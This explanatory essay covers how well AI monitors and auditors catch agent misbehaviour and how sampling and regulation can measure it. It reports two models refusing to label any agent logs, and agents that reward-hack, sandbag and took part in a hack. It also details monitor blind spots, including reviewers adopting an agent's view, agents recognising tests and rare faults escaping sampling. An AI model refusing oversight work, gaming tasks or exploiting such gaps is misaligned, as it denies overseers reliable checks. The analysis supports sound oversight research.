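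Suppose the overseen model and the monitor are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The monitor is then wrong on 20% of the questions the overseen model gets wrong. Now suppose they agree on 90% of questions, which makes their similarity (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Both are now wrong on 15% of questions, so the monitor is wrong on 75% of those the overseen model gets wrong. The monitor is as accurate as before, but it is a much weaker check on this model because it is right on only 25% of the questions the model gets wrong, down from 80%.

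Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. They also found that more capable models make more similar errors. This held on both sets of questions they tested, and in one set it wasn't confined to any one subject. They tested openly available models from 2025 or earlier on exam-style questions, so the overlap may be larger or smaller for today's models reviewing long logs. Even so, the rise in similarity is a good reason not to assume that a more capable monitor will have different blind spots.

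Reviewing a random sample can't correct this by itself if the same monitor supplies the verdicts, because the error is in the verdicts themselves, as it was with Chicago's lenient food inspectors. People, or models known to make different mistakes from the monitor, would have to review at least some of the sample.

### How good are AI reviewers?

METR, an AI evaluation group, relied on AI reviewers when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR's small team spent about $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence, or about $300 per transcript. METR warned that one reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was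 reading. Shared training is one possible reason, but a long, confident account could also sway a reviewer with little in common with the agent.

Hall and Thompson then tested five models as auditors on agent logs that people had labelled for misbehaviour. With the auditors set to raise a false alarm on 5% of logs without misbehaviour, the best caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score. They caught around 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from agents that researchers had instructed to underperform, so the figure may not apply to agents that underperform without being told to.

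Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs. If a monitor refused to label only the most alarming logs and the developer left those logs out of the training data, the missing verdicts would be far from a random sample.

Shared blind spots seem most likely when a model assesses its own conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of those the classifier rates high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The circularity is limited because the main question is usually whether the user wants something harmful, not whether Claude made a mistake. But a user who fools Claude during the conversation may fool it again in the assessment.

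The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it doesn't establish what share of all harmful conversations self-assessment finds. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 600 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 468. It might flag none of the other 400 or all of them, so its true catch rate could be from 47% to 87%. Human review of a random sample would help narrow the range if harmful conversations were common enough to appear in the sample.

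### The arithmetic of rare faults

The main difference between AI oversight and restaurant inspection is that serious AI faults may be very rare. Inspectors who visit 100 restaurants at random will probably find several in violation, while a developer's staff who read 3,000 logs at random may find no serious faults.

If a share p of all logs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n logs contains no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible after a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

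(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one log in 1,000 is faulty. In a set of 10 million logs, up to about 10,000 could still be faulty. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 20,000.

| Faulty logs among 10 million | Average number in a random 3,000 | Chance of finding none | Random logs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
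|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 2.6 million |

If ten logs in 10 million record an agent trying to do something catastrophic, developers have no realistic chance of finding them by reading logs at random. They need a monitor or some other way to choose which logs to read.

Reviewers can't work out the total number of faults from only the logs that an AI monitor flags. Suppose the monitor flags 5,000 logs and reviewers confirm 800 faults. They would see the same flagged logs whether there were 1,000 faults in all and the monitor caught 80% of them, or 10,000 and it caught 8%.

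Doing both gives a range for the total number of faults. If there are 800 confirmed faults and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged logs contains none, the total lies between 800 and about 10,800. That range is much too wide to show whether this year's agents are slightly better than last year's, but it rules out something like 100,000 missed faults.

The developer can find more faults per review by sampling heavily where the monitor is unsure, but this weakens the guarantee about the remaining logs. Suppose 100,000 unflagged logs have middling scores and 500 of them are faulty. Reviewing a random 2,000 of these would turn up about ten faults, which would be very useful for training the next monitor. Only 1,000 reviews would then remain for the 9.9 million logs with low scores. Even if those reviews turned up no faults, the low-scoring logs could still contain nearly 30,000.

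AI reviewers could read far more than 3,000 logs, but people would have to check their false alarms. In 10 million logs with 1,000 faults, an auditor that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of fault-free logs would catch 800 faults and raise about 500,000 false alarms, or 625 for every fault caught. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would still be about 125 for every fault caught. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a much lower ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, but such ratios get worse as faults get rarer.

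Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where a developer must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That second use depends on a correction for the auditor's errors:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the same auditor, with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, flags 12.5% of logs, the estimated true rate is 10%. Using a false-alarm rate of 4% instead would raise the estimate only to 11%. If just 0.1% of logs are faulty, the auditor flags about 5.1%, nearly all of them wrongly. Using 4% instead of 5% would then raise the estimate from 0.1% to 1.4%. The method therefore suits common faults, such as cheating on tests, but is unreliable for the rare ones that developers fear most.

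The makeup of a test set matters for the same reason. The set that Sheahan used to compare judges contains a higher share of problem conversations than real traffic. This makes the comparison practical, but it also means a judge will raise more false alarms for each real problem in ordinary use than in the test.

### How online platforms count what they miss

Online platforms have dealt with a similar problem for years. The number of posts their classifiers remove can rise because people post more banned content or because the classifiers improve. Facebook and YouTube therefore also estimate the prevalence of banned content from random samples, which they draw separately from the classifiers' flags.

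Facebook has reviewers check a sample of content views to estimate what share of all views contained something banned. In November 2020 it reported that hate speech accounted for 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the previous quarter, and that it had found about 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user complained. The 95% covers only hate speech that Facebook or its users found, so it could stay high even if most hate speech went unnoticed. The sample of views, however, can include posts that neither users nor classifiers had flagged.

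YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate, which it estimates by sending a sample of videos to reviewers. It estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules.

Counting views gives a post seen by a million people more weight than one seen by ten. An AI developer might similarly want to sample actions in proportion to the damage they could do, so that a log from an agent with access to a bank's payments would be more likely to be reviewed than one from an agent that sorts holiday photographs. Because the developer would know each log's chance of being reviewed, it could still estimate the rate for all logs.

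Even platforms have trouble measuring rare violations by random sampling. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points would require a simple random sample of about 380,000 views. Facebook samples more heavily where violations are more likely. For the rarest kinds of banned content, such as terrorist propaganda, it has published only an upper limit, for example 0.05% of views.

Platforms' experience supports keeping two sets of figures, one for what the monitor caught and one for what a random sample contains. Reviewers can still mislabel what they sample. They can miss a coded insult, and they will probably find it even harder to spot subtle sabotage in a log of millions of tokens. Platform users also mostly don't know when their posts are sampled, whereas an AI agent might learn to recognise how its developer tests it.

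### Who inspects the developers?

Public authorities that check AI developers depend on these internal systems for much of their evidence. These authorities oversee far fewer companies than a tax agency or a health department does, so they could check every one.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like the rule that inspectors must visit every mine, it means that no one chooses which of the covered companies to inspect. Auditors must still choose what to examine inside each company, because they can't read every log. If they return each year to the products where they found problems the year before, a feedback loop can develop within a single firm.

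California and New York rely more on what developers report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days under California's SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's law once it takes effect in January 2027. A company may leave things out of its reports, as employers may with injury reports. Its monitors may also miss an incident, in which case the company has nothing to report and the state misses the incident too.

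Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable incidents a year. One has good monitors and detects 16, and the other detects 4. If both report honestly, the careful company looks four times as dangerous. A state that used the reports to decide whom to investigate would go to the careful company, find more incidents there and conclude that it had chosen correctly. It would do better to ask how each company looks for incidents, and how many planted faults its monitors catch, before comparing the numbers.

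The European Union's approach comes closest to the selection models used for tax and workplace inspections. Its 2019 market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, requires national authorities to choose their checks according to risk. They must consider factors including possible hazards, complaints and a company's past violations. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself under separate powers.

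Past records exist mainly for companies that someone has already checked, so authorities that gave those records a lot of weight could keep returning to known offenders. Complaints would lead authorities to some other companies, but users would rarely complain about faults they can't see.

| Approach | How companies come to be checked | Loop it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Every large frontier developer has an annual audit | None between companies, but auditors may keep returning to the same products within one |
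| California and New York | Developers report their own serious incidents | Companies that detect little look safe and attract little attention |
| EU market surveillance | Authorities choose by risk, including past record and complaints | Authorities learn most about companies they already suspect |

Choosing a few companies by lottery would add little where only a handful exist. An auditor could instead visit all of them and draw logs at random from a list covering every place where each company's models run. The auditor should make the draw, since a company that chose the sample could leave out its worst logs. If the auditor found no faults in 3,000 logs from each of ten companies, it could conclude that the fault rate at each company was below about 0.1%. If the companies had equal numbers of logs, it could also conclude that their combined rate was below about 0.01%.
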